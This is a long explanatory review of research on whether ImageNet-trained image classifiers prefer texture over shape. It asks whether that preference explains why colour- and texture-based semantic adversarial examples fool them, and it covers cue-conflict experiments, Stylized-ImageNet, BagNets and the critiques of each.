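# Does texture bias explain why image classifiers are fooled by changes of colour and texture?

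## What are shape, texture and colour cues, and what is a semantic adversarial example?

An image classifier is a program that assigns a picture one name from a fixed list, such as "tabby cat" or "pier". Most modern classifiers are neural networks trained on many labelled photographs. Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, reported that common networks tend to go by an object's surface rather than its outline. For example, a picture of a cat with an elephant's skin was labelled "Indian elephant". Hosseini and Poovendran (2018), in *Semantic Adversarial Examples*, showed that shifting the colours of a photograph can make a network misclassify it even though a person can still easily recognise the object. Later attacks did the same by changing texture. The question is whether the networks' reliance on texture explains why these changes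 fool them.

### The task and the networks

ImageNet is the collection of photographs on which researchers train and test most of these networks. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014) describes the annual competition that produced the version in common use. This version has 1,000 classes, with 1,281,167 images for training, 50,000 for validation and 100,000 for testing. The organisers collected the pictures from Flickr and other search engines, and paid online workers to vote on whether each one showed its intended class. Each image has exactly one label, and some classes are narrow (120 are dog breeds). Top-1 accuracy is the share of images for which the network's highest-scoring class matches the label. Top-5 accuracy is the share for which the label is among the five highest-scoring classes.

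A convolutional network processes an image in layers. Each layer slides a set of small filters over its input and records how strongly each filter responds at each place. The grid of responses from one filter is called a feature map, and a feature is whatever the filter responds to, such as an edge at some angle or a patch of fur. Between some of the layers, a pooling step shrinks the maps, so that one position in a deep layer summarises a large region of the image. Training sets the filters' values. The last layers turn the maps into a score for each class. Studies of texture and studies of attacks both usually test ResNet-50, a convolutional network with 50 layers.

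A vision transformer divides an image into patches instead of sliding filters across it. *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) uses square patches, typically 16 by 16 pixels, so a 224 by 224 pixel image becomes a sequence of 196 patches. The network turns each patch into a vector, adds a second vector that encodes its position, and passes the sequence through layers of self-attention. Each layer updates every patch's vector using a weighted mixture of all the patches' vectors, however far apart the patches are. A convolutional network has a built-in preference for nearby pixels, whereas a vision transformer has to learn almost all spatial relations from data. As a result, the 2020 vision transformers were a few percentage points less accurate than ResNets of similar size when trained on ImageNet alone without strong regularisation. Pre-training on about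 300 million images more than made up the difference, and the largest model reached 88.55% top-1 accuracy. Since even its first layer can combine distant parts of an image, one might expect a vision transformer to rely more on overall shape than a convolutional network does.

### Shape, texture and colour

A cue is a property of the pictured object that can indicate its class. Geirhos and colleagues use "shape" to mean the set of contours that describe an object's three-dimensional form. These include the silhouette and the inner contours, such as the line where a cat's foreleg crosses its chest.

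Texture is a surface pattern whose statistics are roughly the same from place to place, or "stationary". Two squares cut from a photograph of gravel contain different pebbles but about the same mix of sizes, contrasts and edge directions. Colour is the information left in an image after brightness and layout are removed. A common way to isolate it is to describe each pixel by its hue, saturation (how vivid the colour is) and value (how bright it is). Changing the hue and saturation but not the value can turn a red car blue while leaving its outline and surface pattern mostly unchanged.

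These definitions can overlap. A single bottle is not a texture, because the neck is in one place and the base in another. But in a photograph of a wall of several hundred stacked bottles, any part looks statistically much like any other, so the contour that defines a bottle's shape becomes the repeating element of a texture. This matters in practice because Geirhos and colleagues used pictures like this as the textures for some man-made objects. A network that labels such a picture "bottle" may be using the repetition, the outline of a single bottle, or the green of the glass.

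Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, define shape and texture differently. They divide shape into global shape (the object's outline) and local shape (the contours of its parts), and use "texture" only for repetitive patterns and fine surface detail. By these definitions, much of what the earlier experiments counted as texture also included colour and local shape. Researchers who use different definitions can therefore agree on what a network does but disagree on whether it prefers texture.

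### Gram matrices and style transfer

Anyone who wants to move a texture from one image to another needs a way to write it down. The vision scientist Béla Julesz proposed decades ago that a texture is nothing over and above certain statistics, so that two images with the same statistics should look like the same texture. Gatys, Ecker and Bethge (2015), in *Texture Synthesis Using Convolutional Neural Networks*, applied this idea to the features of a trained network. Their summary of a texture is the Gram matrix. For one layer of the network, let $F_{ik}$ be the response of feature $i$ at position $k$. The entry for features $i$ and $j$ is then

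$$G_{ij} = \sum_k F_{ik}F_{jk}$$

This sum is large when the two features respond strongly at the same positions. Because it runs over all positions, the matrix records which features occur together but not where.

The Gram matrix $G$ depends on how strongly features occur together, but not on where in the image they occur. Suppose a layer has two features, A for curved edges and B for green, and an image has four positions. A responds with (2, 2, 0, 0) and B with (1, 1, 0, 0), so there are green curves in the first two positions. Then $G_{AA}$ = 4 + 4 = 8, $G_{BB}$ = 1 + 1 = 2 and $G_{AB}$ = 2 + 2 = 4. If the green curves move to the first and third positions, the responses become (2, 0, 2, 0) and (1, 0, 1, 0), and all three numbers stay the same. But if the curves stay in the first two positions and the green moves to the last two, B's response becomes (0, 0, 1, 1) and $G_{AB}$ drops to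 0.

Gatys, Ecker and Bethge produced new samples of a texture by starting from random noise and adjusting the pixels step by step until the Gram matrices in several layers matched those of the original. For natural textures, the results were almost indistinguishable from the source. For a photograph of an object, the method kept small regions intact but scrambled their arrangement, and these regions grew as deeper layers were included. A Gram matrix from a deep layer can therefore preserve whole pieces of an object, so the bottle problem also arises when texture is defined by Gram matrices.

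The same paper contains a result that helped start the debate about texture. A linear classifier given only the Gram matrix of VGG-19's last pooling layer, which discards the positions of the features, reached 87.7% top-5 accuracy on ImageNet, against 88.6% for the full network. This is suggestive, but each feature in such a deep layer covers a large part of the image, so the result does not show that fine surface pattern alone is enough to classify images.

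The Gram matrix also doesn't capture everything that people mean by texture, though it is a useful approximation. de Paolis, Anselmi and colleagues (2026), in *Perceptual misalignment of texture representations in convolutional neural networks*, computed Gram matrices in 12 convolutional networks for 5,640 pictures that people had sorted into 47 kinds of texture, such as "striped" or "woven". When they grouped the pictures by the similarity of their matrices, the groups recovered at most about 2.7 of the 5.5 bits of information in the human categories.

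Style transfer combines the Gram matrix with a second requirement. Given a content image and a style image, it searches for a new image that minimises

$$L = \alpha L_{\text{content}} + \beta L_{\text{style}}$$

The content term compares the new image's features with those of the content image position by position, which preserves the layout. The style term compares the new image's Gram matrices with those of the style image, which brings in the texture. The weights α and β set the balance between the two terms. Geirhos and colleagues used this method to make cue-conflict images, such as the cat with elephant skin, and a faster variant to repaint all of ImageNet in the styles of random paintings. However, Gatys, Ecker and colleagues (2016) point out in *Controlling Perceptual Factors in Neural Style Transfer* that the output also copies the style image's colours. For example, a photograph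 of a farmhouse repainted after van Gogh takes on van Gogh's palette. Swapping texture this way therefore changes the colours too, unless someone takes steps to prevent it.

### Adversarial examples, small and semantic

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered so that a model gets it wrong. In the classic version, the alteration is tiny. Given an image $x$ and a classifier $F$, the attacker looks for a pixel change $\delta$ such that $F(x+\delta) \neq F(x)$ while its size $\|\delta\|_p$ stays below some small bound. The subscript $p$ indicates how size is measured, and these measures are called Lp distances. L2 is ordinary straight-line distance, the square root of the summed squares of all the changes. L∞ is the largest change to any single pixel value, so a bound of 4/255 means that no red, green or blue value can change by more than 4 on a scale from 0 to 255.

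If no pixel moves by more than 4 steps, nobody needs to check whether the picture still shows a cat. But this bound also rules out many changes that would never confuse a person, such as painting a red bus blue, which moves some pixel values across most of their range.

Semantic adversarial examples drop the bound. Hosseini and Poovendran write $\Omega$ for human vision and ask for an image $x^*$ with

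$$\Omega(x^*) = \Omega(x) \quad \text{and} \quad F(x^*) \neq F(x)$$

That is, people see the same object, but the classifier's answer changes. *SCOOTER* (Fazlija, Zühlke and colleagues, 2025) uses the term "unrestricted adversarial example" and also requires people to rate the altered image as about as unmodified as a real one.

Without the bound, researchers have to check the human half of the definition, and the evidence on it is weaker than one would like. Hosseini and Poovendran judged their images by eye. In *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples via Semantic Manipulation*, Bhattad, Chong and colleagues (2019) built one attack on colour and one on texture, then showed online workers an original and an altered image side by side and asked which was realistic. Workers picked the altered image 43% to 48% of the time for colour and 41% to 43% for texture, where 50% would mean that they could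 not tell. Fazlija and colleagues later had 346 people rate single images from −2 ("definitely modified") to +2 ("definitely real"), and people noticed the changes made by all six attacks tested. Images from Bhattad and colleagues' colour attack averaged −1.67, against 0.92 for untouched photographs. The two studies may disagree partly because Fazlija and colleagues attacked a network that its makers had hardened against small perturbations, and fooling it may take cruder changes.

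Both studies asked people whether the picture looked edited. Neither asked them to name the object, though the definition of a semantic adversarial example depends on people still naming it correctly. A garish blue dog looks edited, but people can still tell it is a dog. The direct check would be to show people the altered images and have them choose a class. Geirhos and colleagues did this with their own stimuli, showing each image for 300 milliseconds and then asking people to choose among 16 categories.

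### Attack settings and success rates

In a white-box attack, the attacker has the model's parameters and can calculate which change to the image will raise the score of a wrong class. In a transfer attack, the attacker uses one model, the surrogate, to make the image and then tries it on another. An untargeted attack aims for any wrong answer, while a targeted attack aims for a particular one, such as "golf cart". The attack success rate is the share of attacked images for which the attack achieves its goal.

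These choices strongly affect the reported success rates. The colour attack of Bhattad and colleagues succeeded on 99.8% of images against ResNet-50, the network on which they computed it. The same images fooled two other convolutional networks, DenseNet-121 and VGG-19, 28.6% and 31.0% of the time. Targeted attacks transfer far less often than untargeted ones on ImageNet, according to *Evaluating Adversarial Attacks on ImageNet* (2021). Papers also differ in which images they include when calculating the success rate. *Transferable Perturbations of Deep Feature Distributions* (2020), for example, counts only images that had already fooled the surrogate.

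Untargeted success rates are also unreliable for comparing models, because they can include mistakes the models make on unaltered images. Hosseini and Poovendran, who describe the attacker's task as finding natural images that the model misclassifies, count these mistakes as adversarial examples with zero perturbation. An attack that changes nothing therefore has a success rate equal to the model's clean error, its error on unaltered images. The ordinary ResNet-50 of Geirhos and colleagues had a top-1 accuracy of 76.1%, and the same network trained only on stylized images had 60.2%, so this attack would have success rates of 24% and 40%. Suppose that another attack breaks a fifth of the images each network had right, and that the images already wrong stay wrong. The reported rates would be 39% and 52%, and the stylized network would look much weaker, though the attack was equally effective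 on both.

One remedy is to attack only images that the model already classifies correctly, as Fazlija and colleagues do. In a transfer attack, the model being attacked must classify them correctly, not just the surrogate. Otherwise, a study should report the clean error alongside the success rate. Targeted success rates hardly need this correction, because a random mistake seldom matches the one chosen class out of 1,000.

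Flaws in the labels also distort the clean error. Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026), in *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, relabelled the ImageNet validation images and found that about 12% of the original labels were wrong and that a third of the images had more than one valid label. If a picture shows both a desk and a computer mouse, an attack can be counted as successful when it only changes the classifier's answer from one correct object to the other. Fazlija and colleagues avoided this problem by keeping only images with a single ImageNet object.

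A preference for texture might explain why colour and texture attacks succeed. These attacks change an object's surface but leave its shape mostly intact, so a network that gave more weight to shape would presumably be harder to fool. However, the evidence for texture bias comes from cue-conflict images, which, according to *Revisiting Shape and Texture Reliance with Category-Separability-Calibrated Suppression* (2026), measure which cue dominates when cues disagree, rather than how much ordinary recognition depends on each.

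## How was it shown that ImageNet networks prefer texture to shape?

Geirhos and colleagues designed their experiment to test whether convolutional networks recognise objects by shape or by texture. In the mid-2010s, the usual view was that they use shape. On this view, early layers detect edges, later layers combine the edges into parts such as wheels, and the last layers combine the parts into objects such as cars. Features in deep layers often respond to recognisable parts of objects, which gave this view some support, but other results pointed to texture.

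### Scrambled images and small patches

In *Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-local-Features models works surprisingly well on ImageNet*, Brendel and Bethge (2019) scrambled photographs of objects with the Gram-matrix method and tested VGG-16, a 16-layer convolutional network, on the results. Its accuracy fell only from 90.1% to 79.4%, though people find many of these images very hard to recognise. The test somewhat favours VGG-16, because the scrambling preserves the statistics of VGG's own features. There is no equivalent test for ResNet-50, because the method does not work with ResNets.

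Brendel and Bethge then built a network that cannot use the arrangement of an object's parts at all. They took a ResNet-50 and replaced many of its 3 by 3 filters with 1 by 1 filters, so that each feature in the last layer depends on a small square of the image, either 9, 17 or 33 pixels wide. This network, a BagNet, scores each patch separately for every class and then averages the scores:

$$s_c = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{p=1}^{N} w_c \cdot f(x_p)$$

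Here $x_p$ is one of the $N$ patches, $f(x_p)$ is its list of 2,048 features, and $w_c$ holds the weights for class $c$. The sum doesn't depend on where the patches are, so a picture of five loose wheels would give a BagNet more evidence for "bicycle" than a picture of a bicycle.

BagNets were surprisingly accurate. With 17-pixel patches, their top-5 accuracy on ImageNet was 80.5%, about the same as that of AlexNet, which won the ImageNet competition in 2012. With 33-pixel patches, it was 87.6%. Geirhos and colleagues report 70.0% even with 9-pixel patches, each covering about one six-hundredth of the image, compared with 92.9% for an ordinary ResNet-50.

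So a network can get most ImageNet photographs right without using overall shape, but this is not quite the same as using texture. Among the highest-scoring patches, Brendel and Bethge found beaks for flamingos, which are small shapes rather than textures, and lettering for book jackets. For the tench, a large fish, they found human fingers, because people in these photographs are holding up the fish. BagNets also only show which information is sufficient, and ordinary networks may use more. VGG-16 seems to behave much like a BagNet, since masking several well-separated patches at once changed its scores by about the sum of the changes from masking each one alone. This was less true of deeper networks, which suggests that they combine information from distant parts of the image.

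### The cue-conflict experiment

Geirhos and colleagues wanted to know whether networks follow shape or texture when both are available. They collected 160 photographs of objects on white backgrounds, ten for each of 16 categories such as cat, car, bottle and airplane. They also collected 48 pictures of textures, three per category. They kept a picture only if all four networks they planned to test (AlexNet, GoogLeNet, VGG-16 and ResNet-50) classified it correctly. Otherwise, a network might fail to follow a shape because it had never recognised that object.

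The researchers first tested networks and people on images with some cues removed. Both recognised greyscale versions of the objects about as well as the originals, so neither needed colour when shape and texture were intact. The networks did much worse than people on silhouettes, in which the objects were filled in with black, and worse still on drawings of the objects' edges. These results fit the texture explanation, but the networks had never trained on silhouettes or edge drawings and may have failed because the images were so unfamiliar.

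Cue-conflict images reduce this problem because they look more like photographs. The researchers used style transfer to combine each of the 16 shape categories with each of the 16 texture categories, making five images per combination, or 1,280 in total. They excluded from the analysis the 80 images whose shape and texture belong to the same category, because these contain no conflict.

The researchers used WordNet, a database that arranges nouns in a hierarchy, to map the networks' ImageNet classes to the 16 categories. "Tabby cat" comes under "cat" in WordNet, so an output of "tabby cat" was counted as "cat".

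Nine experiments with 97 participants produced 48,560 trials. Ten of the participants saw the cue-conflict images under neutral instructions: they were told to click on the category they saw and that there was no right or wrong answer. Each trial began with a small square, shown for 300 milliseconds. Then came the image, followed by 200 milliseconds of visual noise and 1,500 milliseconds in which to click on one of 16 icons. The noise limits how long the brain can process the image, which makes the comparison fairer to networks that process it in a single pass. The image's display time is 300 milliseconds in the paper's main text and 200 in the appendix, but only 200 fits the stated trial length of 2,200 milliseconds.

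The measure counts only answers that match one of the two cues:

$$\text{shape bias} = \frac{N_{\text{shape}}}{N_{\text{shape}} + N_{\text{texture}}}$$

In *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks*, Hermann, Chen and Kornblith (2019) tested a ResNet-50 on the same images. Out of every 1,000 images, it gave the shape category for 117, the texture category for 484, and some other category for 399. Leaving out the 399 other answers, its shape bias is 117 / (117 + 484) = 19.5%, and its texture bias is 80.5%.

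Shape bias can therefore rise without the network getting better at recognising shapes. Hermann and colleagues also tested a ResNet-50 whose features came from learning to tell how far an image had been rotated. It matched the shape on 14.2% of images, hardly more than the 13.5% of a comparable network with ordinary training. But it matched the texture on only 29.8%, compared with 48.2% for the other network, so its shape bias was 32.3% rather than 21.9%. There are other objections to the test, including those in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026).

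In Geirhos and colleagues' original experiment, people had a shape bias of 95.9%, compared with 42.9% for AlexNet, 31.2% for GoogLeNet, 22.1% for ResNet-50 and 17.2% for VGG-16. Much deeper, wider and more compact networks also preferred texture, as did a network trained on Open Images, a different collection of photographs.

I would trust the direction of this result more than the exact numbers. When Geirhos and colleagues later tested versions of the networks from another software library, AlexNet's shape bias was 25.3% and VGG-16's was 9.2%. The networks' texture bias was also weaker in a control experiment where the researchers made the images by cutting object silhouettes out of texture pictures instead of using style transfer.

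People may follow shape in these images partly because they can't identify many of the textures. In another control, the researchers told ten people to ignore the shapes and click on the texture category, but they still mostly chose shapes. Hermann and colleagues calculated that these participants chose the correct texture only 14.2% of the time, compared with 6.25% for guessing.

Newer training methods have not removed the preference. Gavrikov and Keuper (2024), in *Can Biases in ImageNet Models Explain Generalization?*, compared 48 versions of ResNet-50 that differ only in their training. The original version had a shape bias of 21%. The most accurate version, trained with an improved recipe, reached 80.3% top-1 accuracy and had a shape bias of 17%. A version trained with another modern recipe had a shape bias of 13%.

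### Stylized-ImageNet and the four training schemes

If small patches are enough to classify ImageNet, a network has little reason to learn overall shape. Geirhos and colleagues tested this idea by making Stylized-ImageNet (SIN), a version of ImageNet in which neither texture nor colour is a useful cue to the class. They repainted each image once, in the style of a painting chosen at random from a collection of 79,434. Two images of lemurs might get different brushwork and colours, but the animals' outlines mostly survive.

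They repainted the photographs with AdaIN, which shifts and rescales each feature map of a photograph so that its mean and spread match those of the painting. A second network then turns the result back into an image. They chose AdaIN partly because they had over a million images to repaint, and it is much faster than the step-by-step search used to make the cue-conflict images. They also wanted the training and test images to be made by different methods, so that a network could not do well on the test just by getting used to the quirks of one method.

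The researchers trained and tested BagNets on SIN to check that local texture was no longer enough to classify the images. The table gives the top-5 accuracy of each network when trained and tested on the same kind of image.

| Network | ImageNet | SIN |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 92.9% | 79.0% |
| BagNet, 33-pixel patches | 86.4% | 48.9% |
| BagNet, 17-pixel patches | 80.3% | 29.3% |
| BagNet, 9-pixel patches | 70.0% | 10.0% |

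ResNet-50 lost 14 percentage points and the smallest BagNet lost 60. Some local information remains, since 48.9% is far above chance with 1,000 classes, and a 33-pixel patch can contain an informative piece of contour. But a network has to combine information over longer distances to reach high accuracy on SIN.

Training on SIN alone raised ResNet-50's shape bias from 22% to 81%, close to the human level in many categories. It also lowered top-1 accuracy on ordinary ImageNet by 16 percentage points. Geirhos and colleagues took the remaining accuracy as a sign that features learned on SIN carry over well to natural photographs. But according to their appendix, the network started from weights trained on ImageNet, so some of that accuracy may come from that earlier training.

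They also trained a network on SIN and ImageNet together, then fine-tuned it on ImageNet alone to produce Shape-ResNet. The table compares the four schemes. The accuracies on stylized images, which use only 16 categories, come from Gavrikov and Keuper. Corruption error is averaged over 15 kinds of image damage, such as noise, blur and fog, and lower is better.

| Training of ResNet-50 | Shape bias | Top-1 accuracy, ImageNet | Accuracy, stylized images | Corruption error |
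|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 22.1% | 76.13% | 37.12% | 76.7 |
| SIN | 81% | 60.18% | 90.88% | 77.3 |
| SIN and ImageNet | not given | 74.59% | 91.00% | 69.3 |
| SIN and ImageNet, then ImageNet (Shape-ResNet) | not given | 76.72% | 45.00% | 73.8 |

The paper's missing value for Shape-ResNet matters most, because the name suggests a network that prefers shape, but two other results suggest that it prefers texture. *The shape and simplicity biases of adversarially robust ImageNet-trained CNNs* (2020) reports that a very similar network, a SIN-trained ResNet-50 fine-tuned on ImageNet, had a texture bias of 79.7%, or a shape bias of about 20%. Shape-ResNet also gets only 45% of stylized images right, much closer to the ordinary network's 37% than to its own 91% before fine-tuning. This is not very surprising, because the fine-tuning consisted of 60 passes through ImageNet, where texture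 is useful again. An attack on Shape-ResNet is therefore a poor test of whether shape bias protects a network.

The table also casts doubt on the claim, in the second half of the paper's title, that increasing shape bias improves accuracy and robustness. The SIN-only network has by far the highest known shape bias of the four, but its corruption error is slightly worse than the ordinary network's. On a standard object detection benchmark it scored 70.6, against 70.7 for the ordinary network and 75.1 for Shape-ResNet. The networks that improved had trained on both kinds of image, so more varied training data could explain the gains as well as a preference for shape could. In the paper's favour, the SIN-only network beat the ordinary one on nearly all of a separate set of distortions, including noise and low contrast, though not on blur.

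### Causes of the preference

Training on SIN changed ResNet-50's preference without changing its architecture, so convolution alone can't be the cause. Hermann and colleagues tested this more directly by training networks from scratch to name either the shape or the texture of conflicting images. Some of these images were Navon figures, in which many small copies of one letter form a large letter, such as an H made of small S's. AlexNet and ResNet-50 both learned to name the large letter at least as accurately as the small ones, and AlexNet did so with less data and less training. A BagNet found the large letters harder, as expected if naming them requires information from distant parts of the image.

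Hermann and colleagues then looked at how networks train on ImageNet and found that one cause was random cropping. In standard training, the network sees a random rectangle covering anywhere from 8% to 100% of the photograph, enlarged to full size. A small crop of a dog may contain plenty of fur and no outline, which makes texture the more dependable cue. When they used central crops instead, shape bias rose in all four networks they tested, for example from 19.5% to 28.4% in ResNet-50 and from 28.2% to 37.5% in AlexNet. However, ResNet-50's accuracy fell from 76.6% to 70.7%.

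Altering the appearance of the training images also increased shape bias. Hermann and colleagues applied one kind of change at a time to a random half of the images. Adding noise raised ResNet-50's shape bias from 19.5% to 30.7%, distorting the colours raised it to 25.8%, and blurring raised it to 25.2%. Rotating the images by quarter turns made no difference. Colour distortion didn't reduce accuracy. Its effect on shape bias suggests that some of what the test counts as a preference for texture is a preference for colour, although the experiment wasn't designed to separate the two.

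These effects add up. With colour distortion, blur, noise and crops covering at least 64% of the photograph, shape bias reached 48.7%. Altering three-quarters of the images instead of half raised it to 55.2%, and training three times as long raised it to 62.2%. Here the network did get better at following shape, matching the shape category on 38.3% of the cue-conflict images, up from 11.7%. Its accuracy on hand-drawn sketches rose from 22.4% to 30.5%, but its accuracy on ordinary ImageNet fell from 76.6% to 71.1%.

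Architecture affected shape bias less than training data did, but the effect was not trivial. With the same random crops, AlexNet's shape bias was 17 percentage points higher than VGG-16's, whereas the altered training data raised ResNet-50's by 43 points. Three networks designed to resemble the primate visual system had shape biases ranging from 14.9% to 36.7%. Replacing convolution in ResNet-50 with local self-attention, in which each position draws only on its neighbours, changed shape bias little (20.2% against 23.2%). This result is weak evidence about vision transformers, whose attention covers the whole image.

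The training objective also affected shape bias, but again less than the data did. SimCLR, which learns without labels by matching differently altered versions of the same image, gave ResNet-50 a shape bias of 37.0%. A network trained with labels on images altered in the same way reached 40.4%, so the alterations probably account for most of SimCLR's effect.

Among the 48 ResNet-50s that Gavrikov and Keuper studied, those with more shape bias were consistently less accurate on ordinary ImageNet images. A plausible reason is that texture often helps to identify what these images show. Many dog breeds, for example, have similar outlines but different coats. This trade-off between shape bias and accuracy does not hold across architectures. Among 16 accurate networks that Hermann and colleagues trained in the same way, the more accurate ones tended to have more shape bias.

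### Shape information inside texture-biased networks

A network can prefer texture in its answers and still represent shape internally. To test whether ImageNet networks do this, Hermann and colleagues took AlexNet and ResNet-50 networks trained on ImageNet, froze their weights, and fed them the cue-conflict images. They then trained one linear classifier to predict the shape category from the activations of a given layer, and another to predict the texture category. They tested both on images made from objects and textures left out of the classifiers' training. Random guessing would be right 6.25% of the time.

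At the end of AlexNet's convolutional layers, the linear classifiers identified shape 77.9% of the time and texture 65.6% of the time. Just before ResNet-50's final pooling step, they identified shape 66.2% of the time and texture 80.9% of the time. Accuracy for shape fell in later layers, so the networks seem to lose some shape information before the output. Still, ResNet-50 retains far more information about shape than its output suggests, since it classifies fewer than one in six of these images by shape. The experiment does not show that the network uses this information on ordinary photographs, because a linear classifier can detect information that the network's own last layer does not use.

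*Shape or Texture* (2021) compared ResNet-50s trained on ImageNet and on SIN, and found that training on SIN seems to affect mainly the last two stages of the network. As more dimensions encode shape, fewer encode texture. But even the ImageNet-trained network, which was very sensitive to texture at first, came to encode more shape as it trained.

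## Does the cue-conflict test show what networks rely on?

The cue-conflict test measures preference, which is the cue that decides the answer when shape and texture point to different classes. This can differ from reliance, which is how much accuracy falls when a cue is removed. Suppose a network recognises a cat equally well from its outline or its fur. It will still answer "cat" if someone blurs the fur or breaks up the outline, so it does not depend on either cue alone. But if it is shown a cat with elephant skin, and the skin gives even a slightly stronger signal, it will answer "elephant" every time and have a shape bias of 0%.

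Burgert and colleagues argue that the cue-conflict results provide little evidence of what networks rely on, because a cue can determine a network's answer just by being more conspicuous than the other. They also object to the test images and to the way people gave their answers.

### Colour and contours in the texture images

One objection is that the "textures" also included other cues, such as contours and colour. In one image, a boat takes its texture from a picture of chairs, and some contours of the chairs remain after the style transfer. A network that answers "chair" may be responding to those contours or to the colours.

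To test for this kind of leakage, Kim and colleagues compared how well ImageNet networks recognised each class from cue-conflict images with how well they recognised it from silhouettes and edge drawings. Accuracy on the shape cue correlated with accuracy on edge drawings, but much less with accuracy on silhouettes. Accuracy on the texture cue also correlated with accuracy on the pure shape images, which suggests that the texture cue contains some shape information.

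Geirhos and colleagues had in effect already conceded this, since their definition allows a texture to contain small shapes. They were contrasting local information with the shape of the whole object. On this reading, networks still favour something local over overall shape, and the objection only changes what it is called. Colour is probably the smaller part of the mixture. In Burgert and colleagues' own experiments, an ordinary ResNet-50 kept 92% of its accuracy on greyscale photographs. That figure measures reliance on colour, though, and colour could still decide the network's answer when cues conflict.

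### Texture in the background

Style transfer applies the texture to the whole image, including the empty space around the object. The shape occupies only part of the image, so the texture class has an advantage in any network that adds up local evidence from every position.

This objection has the most direct experimental support. Wolff and Wolff (2022), in *Signal Strength and Noise Drive Feature Preference in CNN Image Classifiers*, covered the background of the original cue-conflict images and gave them to the same ImageNet-trained ResNet-50. The last two columns of the table follow from the shape bias and the share of images that the network assigned to either cue.

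| Change to the images | Shape bias | Answers matching shape | Answers matching texture |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 21.4% | 14% | 52% |
| Landscape as background | 55.2% | 32% | 26% |
| White background | 66.3% | 44% | 22% |
| White background, object at half size | 87.7% | 50% | 7% |
| White background, object at quarter size | 89.1% | 38% | 5% |

The network went from mostly following texture to mostly following shape without any retraining. Shape answers tripled, so the change was not just a loss of texture answers. A white background also makes the outline stand out, which exaggerates the effect somewhat, but the network still followed shape more often than not when the background was a landscape. Shrinking the object favours shape because halving its width halves the length of its outline but quarters its textured area.

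Geirhos and colleagues' control experiment with silhouettes cut from texture pictures also used a plain background, yet the networks still favoured texture. Wolff and Wolff point out that such silhouettes lose the contours inside the object, which style transfer keeps. So the silhouettes put shape at a disadvantage in a different way.

Tartaglini, Vong and Lake (2022), in *A Developmentally-Inspired Examination of Shape versus Texture Bias in Machines*, used a procedure from research on how children learn words. They gave a network an anchor image, one with the same shape, and one with the same texture, then checked whether its internal features for the anchor were closer to those for the shape match or the texture match. With the original backgrounds, ResNet-50 chose the shape match only 2% of the time. With white backgrounds, it chose shape slightly more often than texture, while the vision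 transformers they tested chose shape 70% to 80% of the time. An untrained ResNet-50 also favoured shape, which suggests that the preference arises partly because the objects cover the same pixels. But when they moved the objects to random positions, every network still chose shape more often than texture.

The best reply is that people saw the same backgrounds and still followed shape. Textured backgrounds can't explain why people and networks differ, although they explain much of why the networks score so low. Tartaglini and colleagues suggest that networks may have trouble separating an object from its surroundings. If so, part of what the test measures as texture bias is a failure to ignore the background.

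### Icons and human answers

Participants in the original experiment clicked on icons that were silhouettes. Someone who noticed both a cat's outline and an elephant's skin might have clicked on the cat icon because it looked more like the picture. Tartaglini and colleagues raised this possibility in 2022, and Burgert and colleagues made it one of their main objections.

In Geirhos and colleagues' control experiment, people told to pick the texture still mostly picked the shape. This is only a partial answer, because those participants used the same icons. Kim and colleagues provide a better one by asking 22 people to name both the shape class and the texture class of cue-conflict images. People got the shape right 78% of the time and the texture 42% of the time. Their agreement with each other (Fleiss' kappa, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect) was 0.73 for shape and 0.29 for texture. So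 people do find the textures hard to identify, even when asked for them directly.

The human score of 95.9% is therefore a poor benchmark. This doesn't affect the networks' scores, because networks do not click on icons.

### Removing one cue at a time

Burgert and colleagues' alternative is to weaken one cue in a photograph and see how much accuracy is left. They used 800 ImageNet photographs, 50 from each of 16 categories, mostly ones that a ResNet-50 already classified with high confidence. They made four altered versions of each:

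- **Without global shape:** they cut the image into a 3 by 3 grid and shuffled the squares, each about 75 pixels wide.
- **Without local shape:** they did the same with a 6 by 6 grid, which gives squares about 37 pixels wide.
- **Without texture:** they applied a bilateral filter, which averages each pixel with nearby pixels of similar colour. This smooths fine patterns but keeps strong edges.
- **Without colour:** they converted the image to greyscale.

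Twenty participants saw the images for 200 milliseconds each. They chose from an alphabetical list of 16 written category names or clicked "not clear". This list removes the problem with icons. The table shows the share of accuracy that people and networks kept.

| | No global shape | No local shape | No texture | No colour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 96.5% | 76.3% | 97.9% | 99.9% |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83.2% | 27.6% | 79.5% | 92.4% |
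| ResNet-50, modern training | 94.3% | 61.8% | 86.7% | 94.8% |
| ConvNeXt | 93.8% | 60.6% | 91.0% | 96.1% |
| ViT | 93.0% | 63.6% | 92.1% | 97.7% |
| CLIP | 95.9% | 75.8% | 94.9% | 98.4% |

ConvNeXt is a 2022 convolutional network that borrows design choices from vision transformers. ViT is a standard vision transformer, and CLIP is one trained to match 400 million images to their captions. ResNet-50 with basic training kept 80% of its accuracy without texture but only 28% without local shape. Burgert and colleagues conclude that such networks depend mainly on local shape and have no inherent bias towards texture.

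Architecture seems to matter less than training here. A modern training recipe raised the same ResNet-50 from 28% to 62% without local shape, about level with the ViT. CLIP came closest to people.

Part of this improvement may come from familiarity with the alteration. Many modern training recipes include CutMix, which pastes a rectangle from one photograph into another and so gives the network practice with abrupt seams. Of the 12 networks whose training settings Burgert and colleagues list, those trained with CutMix all kept at least 44% of their accuracy on the 6 by 6 grid, while those trained without it kept at most 42%. This is only suggestive, because the networks differ in other ways too, but Burgert and colleagues also warn that some training methods resemble their alterations.

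Using easy photographs and broad categories also makes texture look less important than it is on the full task. Over all 1,000 ImageNet classes, ResNet-50 kept on average 62% of its accuracy without texture and 24% without local shape. Shuffling still did more damage than smoothing in 88% of the classes, with exceptions such as zebra, corn and stone wall. But losing 38% of accuracy when texture is removed is substantial, and most attacks on ImageNet networks target the 1,000-class task.

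### Is "local shape" a kind of texture?

Burgert and colleagues checked their alterations with two measures of texture: how much brightness varies within small windows, and how much fine detail the image contains. Shuffled images scored 1.000, where 1 means unchanged. This was almost guaranteed, because moving a square does not change what is inside it. ResNet-50's drop to 28% on shuffled images is good evidence that it does not classify photographs purely by surface statistics that are the same across the image, since shuffling should then have barely hurt it.

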